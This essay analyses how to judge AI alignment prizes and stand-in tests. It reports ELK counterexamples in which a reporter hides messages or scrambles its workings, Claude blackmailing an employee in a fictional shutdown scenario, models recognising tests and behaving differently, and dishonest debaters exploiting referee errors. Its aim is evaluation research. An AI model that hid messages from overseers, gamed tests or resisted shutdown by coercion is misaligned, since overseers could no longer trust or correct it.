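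Some entrants then tried to close the channels. They stripped out the phrasing or allowed only questions with a few possible answers, and they required all the answers to be consistent with one another. To break these versions, the organisers had to imagine a subtler code. Many possible worlds fit what the owners can see, and the reporter could describe one whose details carry the message. For example, it could encode the message in its answers about the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but the reporter could use less obvious details instead. The organisers weren't sure that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. Their objection now depended on a substantial and pessimistic assumption, so they awarded prizes, including $10,000 for at least one proposal of this kind.

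So the difference between $1,000 and $5,000 or more depended on whether the organisers considered an assumption substantial. They were also unsure whether to award a prize to proposals that limited how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read, because the counterexample had the same structure as one on the list but was technically different. This ambiguity mattered less because most of the entries had other ingredients that took more work to break.

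The organisers received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. They admitted that they had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which they had no time to correct. They also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value, since many interesting ideas didn't meet the condition.

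The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the 30 proposals received before 14 January earned $70,000, an average of about $2,300. The 167 later proposals averaged about $1,200. The totals don't show whether the later entries were weaker or the judging was stricter. The bar could also rise during the contest, because the organisers reserved the right to publish a popular idea with a new counterexample that later entrants would have to answer. A proposal that would have won in January might therefore not win in February.

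Even an apparently clear refutation could be disputed. One entrant argued in the comments that no known counterexample defeated a proposal that had received only an honourable mention. An organiser had grouped it with the proposals to help a second AI. After several exchanges the two discovered that they had been discussing different documents, and the organiser agreed that this version looked more promising than the ones that hidden messages could defeat. The organiser then sketched another counterexample, modelled on an old one, and conceded that the sketch was not yet a formal description. Whether that was a new counterexample, and so grounds for a prize, is the kind of question that the rule didn't settle. (The entrant had won a prize for a different proposal anyway.)

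A second dispute was about realism. The organisers had rejected some proposals because a dishonest reporter might scramble its own workings beyond recognition. The same entrant objected that one published method would take about 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. An organiser replied that under the contest's method a theoretical possibility was enough to reject a proposal, and that large models are already hard to read even when nobody trains them to be. The entrant accepted the ruling but still thought that in practice the people trying to read the model would succeed. Another commenter thought that requiring a strategy to work for every imaginable model ruled out the most promising directions.

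The contest mainly tested a narrow kind of correctness, which was whether a strategy could withstand these objections. It also tested understanding a little, because the organisers gave extra credit for new ideas and counterexamples, though most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered. It did not test future usefulness. The organisers said that the situations they feared might never come up in practice, so a method that would work on every system anyone builds could still have lost.

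An entrant could exploit the rule by complicating a proposal until none of the listed counterexamples quite applied, which is much easier than having a better idea. It is also hard to find a counterexample to a vague proposal, so the organisers asked for at least one version precise enough to implement. They refused to pay separately for each of an entrant's proposals, so nobody could earn much more by splitting one idea into several.

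### Leaving it to the judge

The AI Alignment Prize had almost no criteria. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for novel ideas about aligning smarter-than-human AI. Entries could be any length, but their authors had to have first published them online during the contest. Mowshowitz and Slepnev would judge entries subjectively, and Christiano, who supplied the money, would make the final decision.

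This openness attracted people at first. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported over 40 entries in the first round, far more than they had hoped for, and they tripled the prize money from the planned $5,000. Figures in LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on the forum that hosted the contest, show that the later rounds went less well.

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Awards | Money |
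|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | 40 or more | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The four rounds add up to $60,000, although the summary gives the total as $50,000. In the last round, four in ten entries won something, compared with about one in seven in each of the first two, which should have attracted anyone looking for easy money. The organisers had also lengthened the round to five and a half months in case entrants needed more time. In *Announcement*, the post that gave the fourth round's results, Mowshowitz and Slepnev decided that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form.

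The missing criteria alone don't explain why entries fell, because the rules were just as vague when over 40 came in. One reader did complain when the prize opened that it was unclear what kind of writing the organisers wanted, and so whether trying was worth anyone's time. Another suggested that the organisers link to varied existing articles they would have shortlisted. One of the organisers thought that the novelty had worn off and that the prize offered too little money and prestige. Several people said the winners discouraged them, because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce and mostly came from people already working on alignment. Open judgement is partly responsible for this discouragement. Without a stated standard, entrants look at past winners to see what is good enough, and the winners of a prize with no upper limit on ambition will be intimidating.

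The organisers gave brief reasons for their choices. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Vanessa Kosoy's account of a mathematical research programme. They found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic and liked its explanation of why Kosoy was working on those problems. They gave second prize to two posts by Alexander Turner on limiting an AI's side effects, and were especially happy with the discussion the posts had generated. These reasons suggest that the work added understanding. The organisers said little about correctness, and touched on future usefulness only when they praised the programme's ideas for further research.

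Kosoy's entry is also the best evidence for leaving criteria open. Kosoy commented that the essay would have come much later or not at all without the prize, citing a usual reluctance to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. A contest with a stricter definition of rigour would have reinforced that reluctance, and a useful explanation might not have been written.

Readers also argued about whether the organisers should write down more rules. One objected to an award for a 67-page paper that was already in progress when the round opened, and thought the prize should pay only for work that would not otherwise have happened. Others answered that nobody could measure this and that every winner would have to pretend the prize had been decisive. When somebody asked how a rule might be phrased, a commenter replied that prizes should have only the rules needed for logistics and leave everything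 else unspecified, because entrants would optimise for the wording of any explicit rule instead of its purpose.

This is a good argument against bad rules, but it overlooks how much entrants can learn about a judge's preferences when there are no written rules. Entrants knew that Christiano would decide, and Christiano had published a great deal about which approaches looked promising. After the first round, they could also study the winners. Leaving the criteria unwritten therefore favored entrants who could aim at Christiano's known tastes over newcomers who had never heard of Christiano and had to guess, even though those newcomers might have brought new ideas.

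The prize also gave entrants a reason to wait. One reader pointed out that later entrants could borrow from work posted early, so the best strategy for winning was to publish at the last minute. The organisers partly offset this by offering feedback on early entries. The reader wanted Christiano to promise credit to anyone whose entry helped a later one.

### Changing the judges' minds

Open Philanthropy (2023) made changing a judge's beliefs the main criterion in its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on either of two questions. The first was how likely it is that, by 2043, someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable intellectual work at human cost or less. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended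 on how far it uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about these matters, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts involved.

The organisers tried to prevent Goodharting by keeping the panel secret, so that nobody could write for one judge. But they told entrants that the organisation's published work on AI broadly represented the judges' views, and they gave the range of the judges' starting estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. This seems a better compromise than that of the AI Alignment Prize, which named a judge but didn't state the standards.

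Most of the winners, chosen from 135 submissions, were less worried about AI risk than the funder was. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists titles such as *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A contest that pays for changing minds will tend to favour sceptics when its judges are worried, as these were. A careful essay that confirmed what the judges already thought would have scored low on the main criterion, however sound it was.

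Some readers took the list to mean that Open Philanthropy had become less worried, and one was upset that this seemed to be happening at the worst possible time. Someone replying on behalf of the contest said this was a misreading, because the essays had not collectively moved the judges' views very much. That is surprising, since belief change counted for two-thirds of the marks. The winners' announcement gives no figures for how far anyone moved. Schukraft explains that the judges did not endorse every argument, and sometimes rewarded an essay for its crisp argument even though they rejected its conclusion. The smaller criterion, clarity, may therefore have influenced the results more than its weight suggests.

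Percentage points are a poor measure of how much an essay changes a judge's beliefs. Suppose an essay contains evidence that ought to halve the odds of catastrophe. A judge who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) should move to 33% (odds of 1 to 2), and a judge who starts at 5% should move to about 2.6%. The evidence is equally strong for both, but the first judge moves by 17 percentage points and the second by about 2. If the panel scored essays this way, judges who started near 50% would largely determine the winners. Comparing the odds before and after would solve this, provided that judges recorded their estimates before reading any essays.

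A deeper problem, which no scoring formula can remove, is that judges change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones. Under this criterion, a brilliant false argument that nobody on the panel can answer does better than a modest true one. The contest addressed only its own panel's understanding, and what counted as new depended on what those judges had already read. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

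The approach suits critiques and new framings, whose value lies partly in their effect on a well-informed reader, but it is a poor way to judge a proof. Most of the contest's entries were about how dangerous AI is rather than how to make it safe, so the contest improved the beliefs a funder acts on and helped alignment only indirectly, if at all.

### A journal's criteria

A prize panel could borrow Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria, which are correctness, insight and value. Correctness covers the presentation as well as the proofs, calculations and methods, so a serious caveat has to appear somewhere as prominent as the abstract. Insight means that the work advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems, so a better benchmark score is generally not enough. The work need not be strictly new if it translates or combines existing results well.

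Value is the most demanding of the three criteria. The paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, not something that somebody might need someday. By comparison, TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, from a general machine learning journal, require convincing evidence for the claims and some readers who would be interested in them. A TMLR author whose evidence falls short can claim less. An alignment author who did the same might satisfy reviewers on correctness but fail on value.

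The journal also tests whether a submission's main claim would still be important if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems, impossibility results and formal frameworks can pass, as can a conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong". Editors also want more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed.

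One paper under review at Alignment Journal makes the kind of claim the editors mean. It concerns a panel of AI reviewers that vote on another AI's proposed actions, though no reviewer can be trusted alone. Each reviewer reports whether an action would serve that reviewer's own goals better than a safe default would. The authors prove exactly when a panel that tolerates a given number of objections will leave the human at least as well off, on average, as the default would. The proof doesn't depend on any current model, but a reader would still have to ask whether a real panel could satisfy the condition.

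Hudson's construction of corrigible goals would also pass the deletion test easily. Goodfire's probe method would have more trouble, because the journal rejects unprincipled training techniques that authors evaluate mainly by performance. A paper on the method would have to explain why it should work beyond the small models Goodfire tried. That requirement is fair, and it would be useful for a prize panel to adopt it.

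But the deletion test favours general claims, which are not always the most useful. If developers build the first dangerous AI by enlarging today's systems, a technique that works only on those systems could be more useful than a theorem about all possible agents. The editors partly allow for this, since they welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced current models.

When the journal's founders first described the project, they said that an academic venue shouldn't be overconfident about its ability to assess a paper's long-term impact on the world, and that they would mainly ask whether a paper was sound and deepened understanding. Among the approaches here, this is the most candid treatment of future usefulness. The value criterion is a proxy for future usefulness, based on what researchers need to read today.

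Editors rely on taste mainly when they decide what counts as insight or value. Alignment Journal says it will decline surveys without deep synthesis, yet a review of more than twenty proposed ways to control a superintelligence has gone out to reviewers, so someone presumably thought its synthesis was deep enough. Authors can game the criteria by attaching a small theorem to an ordinary experiment, or by choosing assumptions that make a proof possible and a title that makes it sound relevant. Experienced reviewers know these habits from other fields. Prize organizers usually just announce a winner, but the journal can also qualify its approval, because the review summary that comes with each paper should cover the paper's weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it.

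### How much to write down

None of these organisers escaped personal judgement, so the practical question is which parts of the decision are worth fixing in advance.

Suppose the funder in the earlier 200-entry example adds a written condition that removes 80% of the empty winners. Because no rule fits every good idea, the condition also removes a quarter of the real ones. Later, entrants learn how to satisfy the wording, and the condition removes only 20% of the empty winners.

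| Case | Real awards | False awards | Precision | Break-even value of a real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written condition | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
| New condition | 2.4 | 3.9 | 38% | 2.6 awards |
| Same condition, after entrants adapt | 2.4 | 15.7 | 13% | 7.5 awards |

At first the condition is worth having, even though it excludes some real contributions. After entrants adapt, the contest is slightly worse than it was with no condition, because people submitting empty entries have learned to meet the condition and it still excludes the unusual good entries. In general, a condition raises precision only while it removes a larger share of the empty entries than of the real ones. The commenter who feared Goodharting was right that a rule can end up this way, but a one-off contest may be over before that happens. A funder who runs the same contest every year has more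 reason to revise the conditions between rounds.

This also suggests choosing conditions that are hard to fake, such as withstanding a hostile critic's objections or giving a definition that strangers can apply. An entry with no substance can easily include a required heading or a paragraph on expected impact. Judgement is safer when used later to rank the entries that have passed, because even a misranked entry has met the conditions.

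Vague criteria can look explicit, which may be worse than admitting that the judging is subjective. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* describes a contest with 59 submissions and a panel that used five criteria. One was impact, meaning the potential a solution showed to maximise the chances of a positive future for humanity. Almost any proposal shows some potential, so no entry can clearly fail. A judge who likes an entry for other reasons can give it a high impact score without stating those reasons.

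### One criterion, written badly and well

New framings are the hardest entries to write a criterion for. A bad one might read:

*Entries should offer an original and rigorous new way of thinking about alignment, with the potential to make advanced AI much safer.*

Every author will believe that this describes their own entry, and no judge could point to a fact that proved one of them wrong. A better version would be longer and less inspiring:

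1. The author defines a property that an AI system can have or lack.
2. The panel writes ten new cases that the author has not seen. Two readers, working separately and only from the definition, decide which cases have the property. They must agree on at least eight, and each must put at least three cases on either side.
3. The author uses the definition to argue for a claim that does not already follow from the works on the panel's reading list, which the panel publishes on opening day and does not change. The claim must still matter if any one current model disappears.
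4. The author states what would show the claim to be false, and critics have 30 days to show it.

*An entry fails if the readers agree on seven cases or fewer, if the claim follows from the reading list, or if a critic describes a system that has the property and contradicts the claim. The author may repair the entry once, after which critics have another 30 days. An award means that the concept is clear and adds understanding. The panel makes no finding about its usefulness for future systems.*

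The threshold is eight because two readers who tossed coins would agree on eight or more of the ten cases only about 5% of the time (56 chances in 1,024). The limit on lopsided answers stops a pair who say yes to everything from passing. Fixing the reading list keeps the standard from rising as it did in the ELK contest, though critics can and should still bring new counterexamples.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* would be an interesting paper to try this on. It proposes making the empowerment of designated people an AI's one overriding objective. If one of those people, while drunk, ordered the AI to disable its own off switch, readers might disagree about whether a corrigible AI would obey, since obeying would respect the person's instruction but destroy their ability to correct the AI afterwards. If readers disagreed about three such cases, the entry would fail as first submitted,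 and the authors would know which part of the definition to fix.

An author can still game the rule by choosing a property that is easy to recognise but unimportant, such as answering in complete sentences, and deriving a trivial claim from it. Judges would have to reject the entry because the claim doesn't matter, which is a matter of taste. A more worrying problem is that some valuable concepts begin as half-formed ideas that even their authors can't apply consistently, and these would fail the second condition. A funder could set aside a small part of the budget for such entries, say openly that it pays for them on the judges' hunch, and publish the reason for each choice.

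## Using proofs and tests on today's models as stand-ins

Judges can use written criteria to establish that an entry is clear, and sometimes that it is correct. A funder who also cares whether the entry will be useful for future systems needs evidence before those systems exist. Funders usually get some evidence from stand-in tests, which can be run now in place of the unavailable ones. The ELK contest used imagined counterexamples for this purpose, but judges can also use proofs or measurements on current models.

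Engineers can trust a wind tunnel test of a scale model aircraft because they know how airflow changes with size. Nobody knows the equivalent for AI, so a judge who relies on a test has to assume that it measures something important, that whatever caused the result will still affect later models, and that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. The judge also has to assume that the entrant didn't fit the entry to the test.

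People who expect results to carry over usually argue that progress is gradual. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. If each model resembles the previous one, a test on this year's model is decent evidence about next year's. But a judge funding work on superintelligence needs the result to hold across many steps, and the results of one well-run contest began to reverse after just one.

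### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text and usually get better at most tasks as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Each submitted task had at least 300 examples. Such tasks might reveal bad behaviour that training encourages, and that would therefore get worse as companies build bigger models. One winning task tells a model to write a quote that ends in "heavy" and gives it the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to answer "fonder", apparently because they have memorised the saying more thoroughly.

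The organisers could measure much of what they were paying for.

| Criterion | No prize | Good enough to accept | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trend | Flat, very bumpy or normal | Roughly steady decline | Clear decline at every step |
| Generality | No decline on private models | Decline on some public and some private models | Decline on every model tested |
| Importance | No one harmed and nothing learned | Some harm, or some light on where models fail | Major implications for building or using models safely |
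| Novelty and surprise | Neither | Novel and somewhat surprising | Novel, surprising and instructive |
| Coverage | One narrow version of the task | Several versions | Almost all important versions |
| Reproducibility | Trend vanishes when someone rebuilds the task from its description | Weaker trend | Trend as strong or stronger |

Entrants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3, and the organisers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind. This made the test harder to game, because a task that exploited some quirk of GPT-3 would probably fail on those models. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of the questions. Without that check, an entrant could have made larger models look steadily worse by swapping the answers to easy true-or-false questions. On the winning tasks, people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

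The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds. It offered $250,000 in prizes: a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded only third prizes, 11 of them (one more than planned), totalling $55,000. Many tasks showed a clear trend, but no entrant demonstrated real-world consequences compellingly enough for a larger prize. Even in a contest with so much measurement, the top prizes depended on importance, which reviewers had to assess by argument.

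Measurements can also mislead. One winning task asks whether a piece of logic is valid, and the right answer is "yes" in all 1,236 examples. Small models scored close to 100% and large ones close to 0%. A small model that tends to say yes to everything would score full marks without reasoning at all, so the drop in scores may reflect a weaker tendency to say yes rather than worse reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance.

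### When a larger model arrived

Before the organisers had published their paper, a team at Google that included Jason Wei, who gave the sudoku example, tried the winning tasks on four sizes of a model called PaLM (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*). The largest had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 280 billion for the largest model in the contest, and used about 4.5 times as much training computation as any model in the contest.

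Only four of the eleven tasks kept getting worse. On six, performance fell and then rose again at the largest sizes, and on one it rose throughout.

| Suspected cause of the decline | Still getting worse on PaLM | Recovering or improving on PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Using a redefined symbol; ignoring commands hidden in a text | Copying a sentence with its errors; ending a famous quote differently |
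| The model copies bad patterns from its training text | None | Recognising a valid deduction |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Breaking a pattern on request; choosing the informative clue | Answering questions that contain "not"; rounding to significant figures |
| The prompt contains misleading examples | None | Judging a bet by its odds instead of its outcome; algebra after repetitive examples |

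Wei and colleagues suggest that distraction explains the U shape. A small model can't do either the real task or the easier, distracting one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and is consistently wrong, and a large one does the real task. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the table gives it only modest support. On two of the four tasks where the organisers had attributed the decline to distraction, PaLM's performance still got worse with scale.

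The recovery was also incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger versions of PaLM still did worse than the small ones. The later GPT-4 did well at choosing the informative clue, where PaLM had been declining, but badly at ending a famous quote differently, where PaLM had begun to recover. The prompt mattered too. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to it, performance did not decline steadily on any of the four remaining tasks.

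Trends can also reverse for the worse. On the task with commands hidden in a text, models improved until their training used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Beyond that point, their performance fell because they became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. A judge with access only to small models would have seen steady improvement and concluded that larger models would solve the problem.

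The 11 prizes were still justified, because the tasks taught researchers something about language models, including that such trends can reverse. But a funder who had used the winning tasks to predict what larger models would do badly would have been wrong about seven of them after one increase in scale.

Models differ in more than size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. A judge who gives every model the same short time to reason could miss failures that appear when users allow more.

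### Training towards the test

Developers can improve a test score without much improving the behaviour that the test is supposed to represent. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into this while fixing a fault in Anthropic's models. In one fictional scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that the same employee is having an affair. Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues combined this scenario with two others, in which the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. (A token is a word or part of one.)

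| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

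The two best methods look equally good here, but the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit of behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that researchers had kept separate. Anthropic had also used such scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

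If two entrants had submitted these methods to a prize judged on the blackmail test, they would have tied. The judge could have told them apart only by using a test that neither had trained for, or by examining how similar each entrant's training data was to the test.

The result for advice is encouraging because it carried over from ordinary conversation to an AI acting on its own with tools. However, it comes from small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about scale. Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of several methods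 and Lindsey describes the usual result. A judge should therefore expect a new method to have narrow effects until its author has shown otherwise.

A method's effect can also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were meant to behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the documents differed. A method that works on one company's current model might therefore have a different effect on a competitor's model, or on the same company's next one.

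### Practical tasks in interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Researchers in this field rarely tune their work to the test used to judge it, but for years they used a convenient measure that turned out to be a poor indicator of usefulness.

The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool in this field, is a small network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept a person can name. Researchers can easily measure how accurately the features reproduce the original activity, and newer designs are more accurate. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who tested the tool doubt that this accuracy is a good proxy for the tasks people care about. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders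 on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. On real models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a simple kind of the probe that Goodfire used, which need much less computation. Partly because of this result, the team paused fundamental research on autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods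 could match several apparent successes. The *Takeaways* post admits that promising results repeatedly fooled its writers, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to build a good simple alternative. A prize judge should ask for the same comparison and have someone other than the entrant build the alternative, because the entrant has little reason to make it good.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith and other members of the DeepMind team concluded that they would work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure progress by empirical feedback. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recommends in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* using testable tasks on today's models as stand-ins for important safety problems. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help within about 18 months.

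Such tasks are a fairer test of tools than of basic research. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an early model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023. In October 2026, with modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. A judge who had demanded a useful application in 2023 would have rejected this line of work, though it may still lead nowhere. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Nanda's worry that nobody can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, and adds that it is too early to tell whether the approach will work on the millions of neurons in leading models.

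Practical tasks are still a sensible default for a prize, because a tool can clearly fail them. But a judge should assess entrants against what they claimed. Failing to detect harmful prompts counts heavily against a tool meant to detect them, but much less against a theory of what neurons represent.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. A model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and badly at other times, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

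Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a training method has made a model safe. Suppose also that a safe model always passes a certain test, while an unsafe one passes 10% of the time if it mistakes the test for real use and always passes if it recognises that it is being tested.

| How often an unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that a model that passed is safe |
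|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 91% |
| Half the time | 55% | 65% |
| 90% of the time | 91% | 52% |
| Always | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the judge learns nothing, no matter how many times the model passes. If larger models are also better at recognising tests, misbehaviour in tests will fall as models get larger, even if misbehaviour in use doesn't. A successful method would produce the same trend in test results.

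In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues described this as a possible future problem, but nobody had found a case, probably because models couldn't yet tell when they were being monitored. By the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's interpretability researchers were studying the model's awareness of being evaluated, and Nanda counts their work among the examples that influenced his approach. Qi's version of Claude misbehaved only when told about its grader, which also suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on who seems to be watching.

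Recognizing that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fictional AIs usually do. Claude misbehaved considerably more when they gave the AI in the story a different name. A model may behave differently in a real office than in a scene it takes for fiction.

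Keeping a test secret helps with this problem only until the test is published. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so that the models could not have been trained on descriptions of them. A judge who reuses a published test on later models can't be sure of this.

Judges can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Outside judges can do that only if the developer gives them access or the model is one anyone can download.

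### What a checked proof leaves to the judge

A proof avoids many of these problems because it doesn't depend on a model behaving naturally while someone watches. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce and check. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a formal proof language, to 76,000. The original was too long for any panel to read, but no panel had to read it because a computer can check Lean proofs.

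Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, but an entrant in an alignment contest usually writes the definitions as well as the proof. A computer checking the proof will accept a definition of "safe" that ignores every danger. It will also accept contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. A judge can guard against contradictory assumptions by asking for one concrete system, however simple, that satisfies all of them.

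In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published a theorem about debate between two AIs. It states that if both debaters play perfectly, a referee who can check only short, simple claims will reach the right answer to any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the full reasoning is far too long to read.

A game illustrates the idea. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 20 moves, counting both sides' moves, and each player always has two options. There are about a million possible endings (2²⁰). The referee can find the answer without checking them all by having one AI play White and another play Black, then looking only at the final position. If White can force a win, the AI playing White has a winning reply to every move by Black and will win. If not, the AI playing Black can always prevent it.

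The proof is sound, but it assumes that the referee never misjudges the final position. Suppose the referee misjudges one ending in every 1,000, scattered at random, and the dishonest AI knows which ones. If the honest AI has only one winning reply each time, the dishonest AI's ten moves let it steer the game to any of 1,024 endings (2¹⁰). The chance that the referee misjudges at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. With one mistake in 100,000, the chance falls to 1%. But if the debate is twice as long, the dishonest AI can reach about a million endings, and the referee will almost certainly misjudge at least one of them.

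A judge deciding whether this theorem deserves a prize would therefore want to know how often referees make mistakes and how good the debaters will be. More capable AI systems come closer to the perfect play that the theorem assumes, but they also get better at finding the referee's mistakes, and the theorem assumes there are none. The theorem could become more or less relevant as AI improves, depending on which effect matters more, and the judge can't tell which from the proof.

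Experiments can help, because the theorem shows what to measure. Researchers could plant false claims in debates between today's models and measure whether referees accept them more often as the debaters improve. A contest for theorems could require each entrant to name the assumption most likely to fail and propose a way to measure it. This requirement would be especially useful now that AI can produce many correct but irrelevant theorems.

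### A procedure for using stand-in tests

Prize organisers could combine the most useful of these precautions:

1. Before the contest opens, the judges write two sets of tests. They publish one so that entrants know what to aim at and keep the other secret. The secret tests should differ in kind, as advising a person differs from acting alone. The judges use them once and then retire them.
2. The judges run each finalist's method on at least four sizes of one model and on a model from another developer. They vary how long the models can reason, and compare the method with a cheap rival and with no method at all.
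3. Each finalist states what will happen on the next generation of models, why, and what result would show the prediction to be wrong.
4. The funder holds back part of the award until someone has tested the prediction.

For a method that monitors AI systems, the secret tests could resemble SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of evasive behaviours that Anthropic released in May 2026 to expose blind spots in leading monitors.

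A suitable prediction for a training method might be that it will at least halve misbehaviour on new secret tests, compared with the same model trained without it. The judges should set the threshold, because entrants would choose an easy one. They also need a rule in case the next model hardly misbehaves even without the method, which would leave almost nothing to halve. They could then make the tests harder until the model trained without the method fails at least 5% of the time. For a theorem, the prediction could be about one of its assumptions, such as how often referees will make mistakes.

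Requiring predictions rewards entrants for understanding why something happens. If the Inverse Scaling Prize had required winners to predict the result on PaLM, those who extended their graphs would have been right in four of eleven cases. An entrant who had worked out that a larger model would ignore the distraction could have earned more than one who had only found a steep decline in performance.

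The contest with 200 entries shows roughly how much the procedure could help. On average, the judge passed 3.2 real contributions and 19.6 empty ones. Suppose that 90% of the real ones and 30% of the empty ones then pass the secret tests, and that later predictions succeed for 70% of the remaining real entries and 15% of the remaining empty ones.

| Case | Real entries passing | Empty entries passing | Share of money going to real progress | Break-even value of a real contribution |
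|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stand-in test | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
| Published test that entrants train for, which 90% of both kinds pass | 2.9 | 17.6 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
| Secret tests | 2.9 | 5.9 | 33% | 3.0 awards |
| Secret tests, with 40% of the award held back | 2.9 | 5.9 | 40% | 2.2 awards |
| Secret tests, with the whole award held back | 2.9 | 5.9 | 70% | 1.0 award |

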